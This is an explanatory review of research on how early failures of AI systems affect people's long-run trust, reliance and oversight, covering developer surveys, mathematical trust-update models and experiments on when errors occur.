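# How early failures shape long-run trust in AI systems and oversight of them

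## What it means for an AI system's future to depend on its early record

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to rely on machines that do part of their work, and how well those decisions match what the machines can do. The field developed around autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control rooms, and now includes large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some of this research concerns the timing of failures. A system that performs well enough on average may make its worst mistakes in its first weeks, when its users know little else about it. For years afterward, those mistakes may affect whether people use it, restrict it or check its work.

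Suppose two AI systems are each right in 90 of their first 100 uses. System A gets the first ten wrong and the rest right, while System B gets the first 90 right and the rest wrong. If each user's trust is simply the share of correct answers so far, both users finish at 90 percent. Trust in System A is zero after ten uses and 50 percent after twenty, and it reaches 80 percent only at the fiftieth, while trust in System B never drops below 90 percent. Now suppose both users have an abandonment threshold of 50 percent, meaning that after the first ten uses they stop using a system if their trust is below that level. System B's user stays for all 100 uses, but System A's user leaves after the tenth and never sees the 90 correct answers.

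The order of the failures can be informative. Ten failures in a row at the start, followed by ninety successes, look like a fault that somebody repaired, whereas ten at the end look like a new fault. This makes the result worse, because a well-informed user at the hundredth use should prefer System A, the system whose user stopped using it.

### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well when that person has something at stake. Reliance is acting on the system's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In its account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on. People's confidence in their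 own ability also matters. In a driving study that Lee and See describe, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people in a city they knew than among people in an unfamiliar one.

Programmers are now the clearest example of people relying on AI without trusting it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76 to 84 percent, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Different volunteers answer each year, so these figures cannot show whether individuals trusted AI less as they used it more. More direct evidence comes from a separate poll in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), in which 38 percent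 of people who used AI every day named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have reasons besides trust to act on an output, such as saving time or reducing their workload. Usage is therefore poor evidence of trust, and trust can fall without a fall in use.

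Oversight is the ability and practice of checking what a system does and correcting or stopping it. Verification, which means checking a single output before acting on it, is the easiest part for researchers to measure. People who distrust a system do not always verify its output. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work and published the results in January 2026. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology news site, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded code). If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 percent neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap, but the direction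 of the finding is plausible because 38 percent of the respondents found reviewing AI-generated code more work than reviewing code by people.

Trust can also depend on oversight. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that in the Stack Overflow survey published on 6 October 2026, almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6 percent would trust it with important decisions. If the first group could no longer check AI's work, they would lose their reason for trusting it.

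Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See open with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The ship's crew would have been right to lose trust in the navigation system a day earlier. Losing trust is harmful only when the system deserved more trust, so a drop in trust after a failure is not enough for a study to show harm.

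Calibration has limits as a standard for trust. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good joint performance. If the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases, it makes little difference which one the person believes. It can also be sensible to rely on a system that does a task worse than its user would, if that frees the user for something more important.

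### Why the first weeks might count for more

Early experience may have lasting effects because trust and use form a loop. Trust affects how much people use a system, use gives them evidence about it, and that evidence changes their trust. Lee and See describe how this loop can run in either direction. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they get little information about it and their trust has little chance to grow. They monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even if the system occasionally fails. A small initial difference in trust can therefore become large. An operator slightly more inclined to trust the automation may switch it on and come to trust it more, while another keeps manual control and comes to trust it less.

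Early distrust is harder to reverse when people can observe a system's performance only by relying on it. Someone can ignore the suggestions of software that highlights possible targets on a screen and still see how often they were right. With an automatic pump controller, however, people can see how well it works only while it is running the pump. Lee and See give this limitation as one reason trust did not fully recover in an experiment where the automation became more reliable. They also cite a study in which low initial reliability left trust and reliance lower even after the system improved.

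Much AI software falls between the two. A programmer can read a suggested line of code without accepting it, but a company that has cancelled its subscription no longer sees any suggestions.

### Slow recovery, several stable outcomes, and no way back

Used loosely, "path dependence" means that history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argued that this usage had made the idea less precise, and defined a process as path-dependent if its outcome depends on past events and can depend on their order. By this definition, the process is not path-dependent for the users who keep a tally, since only the number of successes and failures matters to them, but it becomes path-dependent once they have a threshold for abandoning the system.

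Page also points out that what happens in one period can depend on earlier events even if the long-run pattern does not, though discussions of history tend to conflate the two. He illustrates this with balls of two colours in an urn. If you draw a ball, put it back and add one of the opposite colour, each draw changes the odds of the next, but the mixture always approaches half and half. If you add one of the same colour instead, the mixture can settle at almost any proportion, depending on which colours were drawn along the way. A survey that finds low trust a month after a bad launch therefore cannot show whether the launch will affect trust in the long run.

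The claim that an AI system's future depends on its early record has three versions, of different strengths. The weakest is slow recovery, in which the effect of an early failure on trust fades, but slowly enough to do harm. Evidence for it would be two groups who experience the same number of failures in a different order, and whose trust differs at first but converges as they gain experience. The harm can still be serious, because a hospital or ministry may decide whether to renew a contract before trust has recovered.

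A stronger claim is that the same system, at the same reliability, can settle into either wide use or near-disuse, and that early events determine which. This would involve hysteresis, meaning that restoring the earlier conditions does not restore the earlier state. For example, if users leave when a system's reliability drops below 80 percent, there is hysteresis if they return only once it reaches 95, but not if they return as soon as it passes 80 again. (Lee and See use the word for a milder effect, a delayed response that differs with the direction of the change.) Testing the claim would require changing reliability slowly enough for trust to settle at each step, because otherwise an ordinary lag looks the same. The National Academies committee describes a suggestive pattern in which people's trust tends to split into a high cluster and a low one after highly reliable automation fails,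 and differences such as a general disposition to trust do not explain the split well. Two stable outcomes would produce two such clusters, but measuring trust at a single time cannot show that either cluster will last.

The strongest claim is that an early failure can lead to an absorbing state, a condition that is permanent once entered. Final abandonment of an AI system would be one example. No improvement, however large, would bring people back, whereas under hysteresis a large enough improvement would. Political scientists often make a slightly weaker claim. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes some courses of action as becoming "almost impossible to reverse", where "almost" is an important qualification because it leaves reversal possible.

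Page's argument for caution rests on the Ergodic Theorem. Suppose a person moves among a limited number of conditions, such as using a system with checks, using it without checks, and not using it. If the odds of moving stay fixed, and the person can get from any condition to any other, however unlikely the route, then the long-run share of time in each condition is the same wherever the person began. Anyone who claims that early experience has a permanent effect must therefore reject one of those premises. The odds may shift, for instance because they depend on what other people are doing, or there may be no way back, which Page warns is harder to establish than it sounds. If someone who has abandoned the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of trying it again, the abandonment is not permanent in theory, but the average wait is more than eighty years. Page concedes that an equilibrium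 can be so far off that predicting it is meaningless, which is the case here for anyone running a hospital.

A short experiment can demonstrate only slow recovery. If early failures open a 20-point gap in trust between two groups, and the gap halves every 200 uses, it will still be about 18 points after 30 uses. Ordinary noise could hide so small a change, so an experimenter who stopped there might report a lasting loss, even though less than one point would remain after 1,000 uses. A gap that visibly closes during the experiment demonstrates slow recovery, but if it stays open, all three claims remain possible. Distinguishing them requires observing for longer, testing whether people come back when reliability rises above its old level, or knowing of something that blocks their return, such as the retirement of the last employee who knew how to run the system.

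### The willingness to use and the ability to check

A poor early record can make people unwilling to use even a sound AI system. Shein's (2025) article *Stack Overflow* reported that, in that year's survey, 88 percent of developers who used AI tools daily viewed them favourably, compared with 64 percent of weekly users. Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, suggested that people who stay away may be reacting to a steep learning curve or "subpar early experiences". That may be so, but the figures would fit just as well if developers who liked the tools from the start became daily users.

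The other loss is of the ability to check an unsound system, and a good early record can cause it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that, in the long term, doctors' diagnostic skills may deteriorate and medical departments may rebuild their routines around AI systems, with less human oversight. They accept that people can safely lose some speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. But they argue that language models are not yet reliable enough across the skills they might displace, which include the judgement needed to notice a wrong answer. An early failure may even protect this ability, since a team embarrassed by a system's mistake has a reason to keep checking its output. This loss is also slower to reverse than the first. A person can decide in an afternoon to try a system again, but a department with no one left who can judge the output has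 to train or hire someone first.

Whether average performance is adequate depends on the job. A system is adequate if a person who knew its true reliability would still choose to use it for the task, with whatever checks the task allows. Being right 90 percent of the time may be plenty for draft code that a programmer will test, but it is far too little for an autopilot. Lee and See report estimates of the reliability below which trust drops steeply, ranging from 60 to 90 percent depending on the system and the setting.

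An early failure may have a lasting effect even when an AI system's average performance is adequate. Possible reasons include how people weigh a recent failure against a long record; the hot stove effect, in which a bad experience leads people to avoid something and so leaves their overly pessimistic belief about it uncorrected; social proof, the influence of other people's visible behaviour on one's own; and irreversible decisions.

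## Models of how trust rises and falls with performance

A mathematical model of trust is a rule for updating a person's trust after each outcome. Researchers can run the rule over thousands of simulated uses, more than any experiment could include, to see whether the effect of an early failure ever disappears. Most of these models represent trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). They differ in how heavily they weigh failures and how much of the past they retain.

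### Counting successes and failures

The simplest rule is a tally with a head start. People have some expectation of a system before they first use it, and the rule treats that expectation as if it came from earlier, imaginary uses. Someone who expects the system to be right 90 percent of the time, and holds that view about as firmly as if they had watched ten uses, starts with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. Each real outcome then adds one to the matching count, and trust is the share of successes:

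trust = (imaginary + real successes) / (imaginary + real uses)

Statisticians call this a Beta belief, after the probability distribution that describes the person's remaining uncertainty about the system's true reliability. If that reliability is fixed, this is also how Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence, requires the person to update. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) therefore used it as the benchmark for judging how real people revise their beliefs in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

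The final expectation depends only on total successes and failures, not their order. Suppose a user of System A, whose ten failures come first, and a user of System B, whose ten come last, both start with the expectation above. The System A user's expectation drops from 0.9 to 0.45 after the ten failures and climbs back to 0.9 by the hundredth use. The System B user's expectation rises to 0.99 before the failures and then falls back to 0.9.

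An early failure still lowers trust more at the time. A failure on the first use would lower this person's trust from 0.9 to 0.82, while one after those 100 uses would lower it only from 0.9 to 0.89. Each outcome changes a new user's trust more because they have seen few others. An experiment in which early failures cause bigger drops therefore does not prove that people overreact to first impressions, or that the drops last.

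Many people also seem to give failures more weight than successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) accounts for this by having each success add one amount to the count of successes and each failure add a different amount to the count of failures. Guo and Yang fitted these amounts separately for each of 39 people who had carried out a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 rounds. For most participants, the amount was larger for failures than for successes.

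Order still has no effect, because a failure adds the same amount whenever it happens, but trust now settles at a different level. If the system's reliability is *r*, and successes and failures have weights *s* and *f*, that level is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time would settle at 0.78. Regardless of its early record, its users would trust it too little for as long as they used it.

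### When trust falls faster than it rises

Under the counting rule, each new outcome matters less than the last. Another common rule lets every outcome move trust by a fixed proportion, however experienced the user is. A success closes a share *a* of the distance between current trust and 1, and a failure removes a share *b* of current trust:

after a success, *T* becomes *T* + *a*(1 − *T*)

after a failure, *T* becomes *T* − *bT*

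Modellers usually make *b*, the rate at which trust erodes, larger than *a*, the rate at which it builds. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which models organisations that both cooperate and compete, gives typical values of 0.30 for eroding trust and 0.10 for building it.

To find where trust ends up, suppose the system succeeds with probability *p*. The average gain per use is then *pa*(1 − *T*), and the average loss is (1 − *p*)*bT*. Trust tends to rise while the gain is larger and to fall while the loss is larger, so it settles around the level at which they are equal:

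long-run mean trust = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This has the same form as Guo and Yang's limit, with the two rates in place of the two weights. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.3, *pa* is 0.045 and (1 − *p*)*b* is 0.03, so mean trust settles at 0.045 / 0.075 = 0.6. With equal rates it would settle at 0.9, so the asymmetry accounts for the whole shortfall. For mean trust to settle at 0.9 with the original rates, the system would have to be right about 98 percent of the time.

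Trust recovers slowly after a single failure. A failure lowers trust from 0.6 to 0.42, and the next success adds only 0.029. Seven successes in a row bring trust to just under 0.6, so full recovery takes eight. A system that is right 90 percent of the time has only a 43 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the next failure usually comes before the user's trust has recovered. Trust keeps fluctuating around 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

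The effect of the starting point fades within a few dozen uses. With each use, the average distance from 0.6 is multiplied by 1 − 0.045 − 0.03, or 0.925. About 46 percent of an initial difference remains after ten uses, 10 percent after 30, and less than 1 percent after 60. If two users start at 0.9 and 0.2 and see the same results, the gap between them will average less than 0.01 after 60 uses. How long this takes depends on how often people use the system. A programmer may get through 60 suggestions from a coding assistant in a day, but 60 uses of a tool for quarterly forecasts would take fifteen years.

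Order matters under this rule, but the latest outcomes have the most influence. If both users start at 0.6, System A's ten early failures push trust below 0.02, and the next 90 successes raise it to 0.99. System B's user finishes at 0.03. Early failures therefore affect final trust less under the asymmetric rule than under the counting rule.

### How good the evidence for asymmetry is

The idea that failures affect trust more than successes do is older than most of these models. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1993 that trust grows in small steps but collapses quickly. One reason to believe this is that failures are easier to notice. People discuss and remember one wrong dose of medicine, but not a thousand correct ones. The paper also cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues as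 finding that failures change trust about 1.5 times as much as successes do.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Trust that is already at 0.9 can fall much further than it can rise, so even with equal rates of 0.05, a failure would lower it by 0.045 and a success would raise it by only 0.005. Once trust has settled around a system that is right nine times in ten, the average failure has to lower trust about nine times as much as the average success raises it, because successes are nine times as common. At a trust level of 0.6, equal rates would produce a ratio of 1.5. A proper test has to compare failures with equally surprising successes.

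Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) came close to such a test in *The Belief Update Gate*, which reanalysed data from their earlier experiment. In that experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They completed ten rounds of each task and reported after every round how likely the AI was to be right in future. When the researchers held the size of the surprise constant, a correct answer was slightly less likely than an error to change the reported belief. Asymmetry would produce this result, but the researchers point out that it could also arise if people near the top of the scale had no room to move up, or if people reported their beliefs in coarse steps.

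The researchers also compared 18 updating rules on 656 of the ten-round sequences. A rule with separate rates for good and bad news, the same form as the asymmetric rule above, fitted best in 26.1 percent of them. That result shows that the rates were unequal, but not by itself which was higher. A rule in which belief never changes fitted best in 35.5 percent. These best-fit results are uncertain, because when the researchers simulated data from the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified it only 40 percent of the time.

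The asymmetry can also run the other way. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, over 50 rounds. When the AI was overconfident, people's baseline trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). When it was underconfident, their baseline trust changed faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). People seemed to learn most from outcomes that the AI's stated confidence had made surprising. The larger *b* is therefore a reasonable assumption for a system that makes confident mistakes in its first weeks, but it does not hold in general.

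### Models that follow the sequence

The counting and asymmetric rules reduce a person's experience to one or two numbers. A recurrent neural network is less restrictive because it processes events in order and learns from data which parts of the past to keep. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, trained one on data from a game in which people bet up to ten cents on whether an AI's answer was right. They compared its predictions for new users with those of simpler methods, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

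| Information and method | Correct predictions of whether the user accepts the answer | Average error in the predicted bet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same prediction every time) | 69.2% | 3.2 cents |
| AI's stated confidence only (random forest) | 81.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Confidence and averages of the user's history (random forest) | 82.8% | 2.0 cents |
| The sequence of interactions (recurrent network) | 85.0% | 1.8 cents |

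Including a user's history made predictions of their bets considerably more accurate, but accounting for the order of that history reduced the error by only another 0.2 cents. The larger improvement is only partly due to the AI's record, because the most useful piece of history was the user's own average bet so far, which also reflects how bold or cautious the user is. In predicting acceptance, the recurrent network was right on about 24 more of the 1,080 test decisions than the random forest.

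Other models treat trust as a hidden state that must be inferred from behaviour. An influential early example is Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), published in 2015. As *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes it, OPTIMo uses a robot's successes and failures, the person's interventions, reports that trust has risen or fallen, and occasional ratings of trust. It assigns a probability to each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities after each task, first based on how the robot performed and then on what the person did. For example, if the person takes over the controls, low trust becomes more likely.

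Guo and Yang tested their counting model against OPTIMo and an older time-series model by Lee and Moray. The counting model's typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.072, compared with 0.139 for OPTIMo and 0.101 for the time-series model. They attributed its success partly to giving each outcome less weight as experience grows, since most participants' trust varied at first and then steadied. This pattern is evidence against the asymmetric rule, which uses fixed rates. But the comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed people's interventions from its inputs so that all three models would use the same record of performance.

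Guo and Yang's model also received a new trust rating from each person every ten rounds. Prediction is much harder without these ratings. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried to estimate people's trust in an AI assistant from the record of their interactions alone. Its five methods included the AI's accuracy over the last five questions and a running average of its results. For new users, the estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with reported trust, so even the best explained only about a quarter of the variation. Differences between people are probably part of the reason. Four of the 39 people in the drone study reported almost no trust from start to finish, which a rule that applies the same rates to everyone would not predict.

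Some researchers have used hidden-state models to choose a robot's actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports tests of one such model on a table-clearing task, with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects before riskier ones. It sometimes failed on purpose, because the team performed worse when people trusted the robot too much. Whoever decides which tasks a new system gets first therefore partly controls its early record.

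How closely failures are grouped may also matter, at least among AI agents. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less an AI agent checked a teammate's work once the teammate had built up a good record. Trust returned more slowly after a failure than it had first formed, and a cluster of failures did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. A model that only counts successes and failures could not produce that last result, but people may not respond as these agents do.

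### What would make the early record matter permanently

Asymmetry produces low trust and slow recovery, but it does not make trust depend permanently on where it started, as long as the person keeps using the system and seeing the results. The same is true of the counting rule. If people use the system less often when they trust it less, their trust still recovers, but it takes longer, because each use has the same effect. An early failure can have a permanent effect only if something distorts the evidence or cuts it off, as an abandonment threshold does.

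Only a distortion that depends on what the person already believes can make the effect of the starting point last. If the users in the worked example notice every failure but only half of the successes, their mean trust drops from 0.6 to 0.43, but the effect of the starting point still fades.

Under one of the 18 rules that Biswas and colleagues compared, a few early failures could determine whether trust ends up high or low. People whose trust is at least 0.5 discount failures, and people whose trust is lower discount successes. At the rule's strongest setting, a discounted outcome counts as half a success and half a failure. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, someone who stays above 0.5 will approach a trust of 0.95, while someone who stays below it will approach 0.45 and never learn how good the system is. This result depends on strong discounting. If people with low trust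 counted each success as 60 percent success and 40 percent failure, their trust would head for 0.54, and once it reached 0.5 they would start discounting failures instead. Other rules fitted people's reports most often in the study, so this example shows what biased reading of evidence could do but isn't a finding about most users.

The experiments so far are too short to show whether people's beliefs eventually become accurate. In their original study, Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires. One explanation is that people give each outcome half its proper weight, which delays their reaching the right answer. Another is that they stay anchored to their first belief and never reach the Bayesian answer because they only move halfway towards it.

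For example, a person might expect a system to be right half the time, and hold that expectation as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier uses. The system then succeeds nine times in ten. After ten uses, the person's trust is 0.63 under half-weighting and 0.60 under anchoring, a difference that few experiments could reliably detect in one person. After 1,000 uses, trust is 0.89 under half-weighting and 0.70 under anchoring.

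Some people may not learn from outcomes at all. In the reanalysis, 67.3 percent of reported beliefs did not change from one round to the next. Some people reported the same belief in all 30 rounds, although the outcomes they saw were about as surprising as those everyone else saw, and their final beliefs were less accurate. If they reported what they really thought, they kept their first belief throughout. But Biswas and colleagues stress that small changes of mind may have gone unreported, because people tend to use a 100-point scale in coarse steps.

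A modeller can also build permanent loss of trust into a model. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* adds a measure of reputational damage that caps trust, so that when the damage is near its maximum, even consistent cooperation cannot rebuild trust. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether the damage heals, which has to be determined from evidence rather than from the equation.

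### Whether one number can represent trust

The models above treat trust as a single quantity, but critics object that people can trust a system in one respect and not in another. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) draws on psychological research that separates a partner's perceived ability from its benevolence and integrity. This distinction matters for whether trust should recover after a failure. If a chatbot gives wrong answers in its first week, later correct answers are evidence that it has improved, but they are no evidence that a chatbot that leaked private conversations has become safe to confide in. A model that adds every success to the same total would predict a recovery in both cases.

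Even trust in an AI's accuracy may need more than one number, because it can fall over time for the AI's less confident answers while rising for its more confident ones. Li and Steyvers use two numbers, one for baseline trust and one for how strongly a person responds to the AI's stated confidence. In the group with the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell while responsiveness rose. Li and Steyvers' average estimates imply that, over the experiment, people's belief that the AI was right fell from about 65 percent to 13 percent when it claimed to be 50 percent sure, and rose from about 86 percent to nearly 99 percent when it claimed to be 90 percent sure.

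Modellers generally acknowledge that treating trust as a single number is a simplification. *TIP* (2023), a model of how trust spreads through teams of people and robots, lists one-dimensional trust among its assumptions. Srinivasan and Thomason consider only trust in an AI's performance, leaving out morality, fairness and transparency. The argument for using a single number is that it predicts what people do. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The higher they had rated their trust from 0 to 10, the more often they switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors in the study accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, and 8 percent when it was lower. The correlations compare averages for each level of trust, so they overstate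 how well a score predicts any one decision, but the relationship is clearly strong.

People also seem to carry something like a general level of trust from task to task. In the first study by Biswas and colleagues, when participants ended one task with a belief ten points higher, they tended to start the next with a belief three or four points higher. In the betting game, confident errors on one type of question also lowered bets on another type, by a little over half as much.

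A single number can represent trust that has several causes. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates public services in which people's trust depends both on how well an organisation has served them and on how fairly it has treated their neighbours. A single number doesn't show why trust is low, so it doesn't indicate what would repair it. This matters little for predicting a user's next decision but more for long-run predictions, because some kinds of damaged trust may recover more slowly than others, and ordinary successful use may not repair a loss of faith in a system's integrity at all.

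## Experiments on early errors, late errors and recovery

In a laboratory, researchers can show two groups of people the same errors in a different order and see whose trust ends up lower. Psychologists call the effect primacy when the earliest experiences influence a judgement most, and recency when the latest ones do. Experiments on AI systems and robots have found both. In some, a bad start left people wary until the end of the session. In others, people forgave a bad start within minutes, and an error at the end lowered trust the most. Differences in design explain much of the disagreement, and few of the experiments let participants stop using the system, as a disappointed user might.

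### A betting game with five confident errors

Dhuliawala and colleagues at ETH Zürich designed the betting game described in the previous section to find out how long a few bad errors affect people. In each of its 60 rounds, participants saw the simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, placed a bet, and then learned whether they had won. The researchers made up the questions because some participants had looked up the answers in a version with real ones.

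The AI was normally right 70 percent of the time, and it was always right when its confidence was above 55 percent. The control group saw only these normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70 to 100 percent confidence, then another 45 normal ones. After the errors, people in the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and their winnings grew by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence, which reduced bets much less but slowed earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question.

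People who saw the confident errors largely recovered their ability to judge the answers, but they kept betting less than the control group. After question 40, at least 25 questions after the last of the five errors, they judged 90 percent of answers correctly, compared with 92 percent in the control group. But they bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the control group, a slightly wider gap than before question 40. The smaller bets account for nearly all of the lost income, because the small difference in accuracy had little effect on the return from each cent bet. A winning bet paid as much as a losing one cost, so each cent earned about 0.80 cents on average at 90 percent accuracy and 0.84 cents at 92 percent. At either accuracy, people would have earned the most by betting the full ten cents every time.

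Their caution hurt their results, but it had some basis. Over the whole game, a person in this group would have seen the AI give answers with at least 70 percent confidence and be right about 14 times and wrong five times. In the control group, answers with that much confidence were never wrong. Someone who kept a tally would therefore still have had reason to doubt the AI's most confident answers at question 60.

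The gap lasted longer than some models would predict. With the rates from the previous section's example (0.05 for building trust and 0.3 for eroding it), the asymmetric rule would have removed about 96 percent of the initial difference within 25 questions. But producing a lasting gap took several errors. When the researchers repeated the game with a single confident error, bets dropped by half a cent, which could have been chance. Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine did not lower them any further.

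Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the effect as long-term, but the average session lasted less than seven minutes. They acknowledge that longer breaks between uses, as with an occasionally used search engine, might soften the reaction. The errors came early, but only after participants had seen ten normal answers. The game shows that the effect of errors can last for dozens of questions after the errors stop. Because no group saw the errors late, it does not show that early errors do more harm than late ones.

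### A single error at the beginning or the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when the AI made its mistake. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. Most participants saw it wrongly flag one harmless image as dangerous, and this image came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes. In a preliminary test, other people had rated some of the false alarms as severe and others as mild. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

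Average trust was nearly the same whether the error came first (3.11) or last (3.01). Severity mattered much more when the error came last. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe final error, the lowest of any combination, but 3.35 after a mild one. The effect was clearest in the military role, where a severe final error left trust 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than in several other conditions, including the one with no error. In the social media role, none of the differences was statistically significant.

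Participants' comments suggest that many forgave an early error. One moderator whose AI had got the first image wrong wrote that it went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". People in the military role were less forgiving if the first error was severe. One of them dismissed the 13 correct answers that followed, because the system had shown that it could make substantial mistakes and so humans should always check it. Freel and colleagues conclude that early errors are forgivable unless they are both severe and made in a high-stakes setting. The evidence for this exception is comments like this one, since they report no significant difference in trust involving the group with a severe early error in the military role. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

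In their comments, people in both roles also said they would want a human to review the AI's classifications or have the final say. This wish for oversight does not show up as a drop in trust ratings, and it is sensible for a system that occasionally makes severe errors.

A late error can have a stronger effect than an early one even if people are not especially lenient about first mistakes. Under the asymmetric rule with the same rates as before, a person who starts with trust of 0.6 and sees one error and 13 successes finishes at 0.70 if the error comes first and 0.56 if it comes last. The late error lowers final trust more only because no successes follow it. Freel and colleagues make a similar point in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, citing Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) for the idea that people may forgive an early mistake if the AI performs reliably afterwards.

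Freel and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this. A system that presented its weaker answers first and finished with a strong one might earn more trust than its record deserved. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, users' ratings at the end of a session are a poor basis for deciding how much supervision a system needs.

### First impressions among experts and novices

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that a bad start had a more persistent effect, but only on people who knew enough to recognise the errors. They analysed results from 111 people who had reviewed a system's labels for 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The rest were students, mostly in computing, who knew little about the subject. The system labelled 19 photographs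 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others all the incorrect ones, and everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order made no significant difference to the novices. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell when it was wrong. Experts who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the incorrect labels first started with low trust, and it rose only slightly even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Of these 27 experts, only eight described any increase in trust, and five said it had fallen. One noticed that the system had become much more accurate but wrote that its earlier misidentifications had been "too scandalous".

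Some of the difference between the two groups of experts would have appeared even if first impressions did not last. Nourani and colleagues compared average trust over the eight ratings and found it significantly higher when the correct labels came first. But a person who simply tracked the percentage of labels that had been correct so far would have averaged about 80 percent across those ratings with the correct labels first and about 17 percent with the incorrect labels first, and would have finished at 47.5 percent in either order.

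The size of the changes in trust is stronger evidence. A tally would have risen nearly as far in one order as it fell in the other, but the experts' trust fell a long way and barely rose. This could happen because people react unequally to failures and successes, as in the asymmetric rule, or because their first impression affects how they interpret later evidence. The results of a final questionnaire were less certain, as the effect of order on trust just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) when the researchers analysed experts and novices together.

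The wary experts may have been right, since a system that mislabels more than half of its photographs deserves little trust. But if a developer had repaired the system halfway through, most of these experts would have been slow to trust it.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Position of the errors | What followed the early errors | When researchers measured trust | Effect of the early errors |
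|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Questions 11 to 15 of 60 | 45 questions at normal accuracy | At every question | Bets still lower at the end |
| Freel and colleagues | One image of 14: first, last or random | 13 correct answers after an error on the first image | Once, at the end | Often forgiven |
| Nourani and colleagues | First 21 or last 21 of 40 | 19 correct labels | After every five photographs | Experts' trust stayed low; order did not affect novices |

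A single trust rating at the end of a session makes late errors look worse, because participants have just seen them. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) raised this objection to earlier work on robots in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. They argued that ratings collected after a run hide changes in trust during the run and are open to both primacy and recency effects. These changes matter in practice because users make decisions throughout a session. If trust collapses in the first hour and returns by the fifth, a rating in the fifth hour will miss the period when users were most likely to switch the system off.

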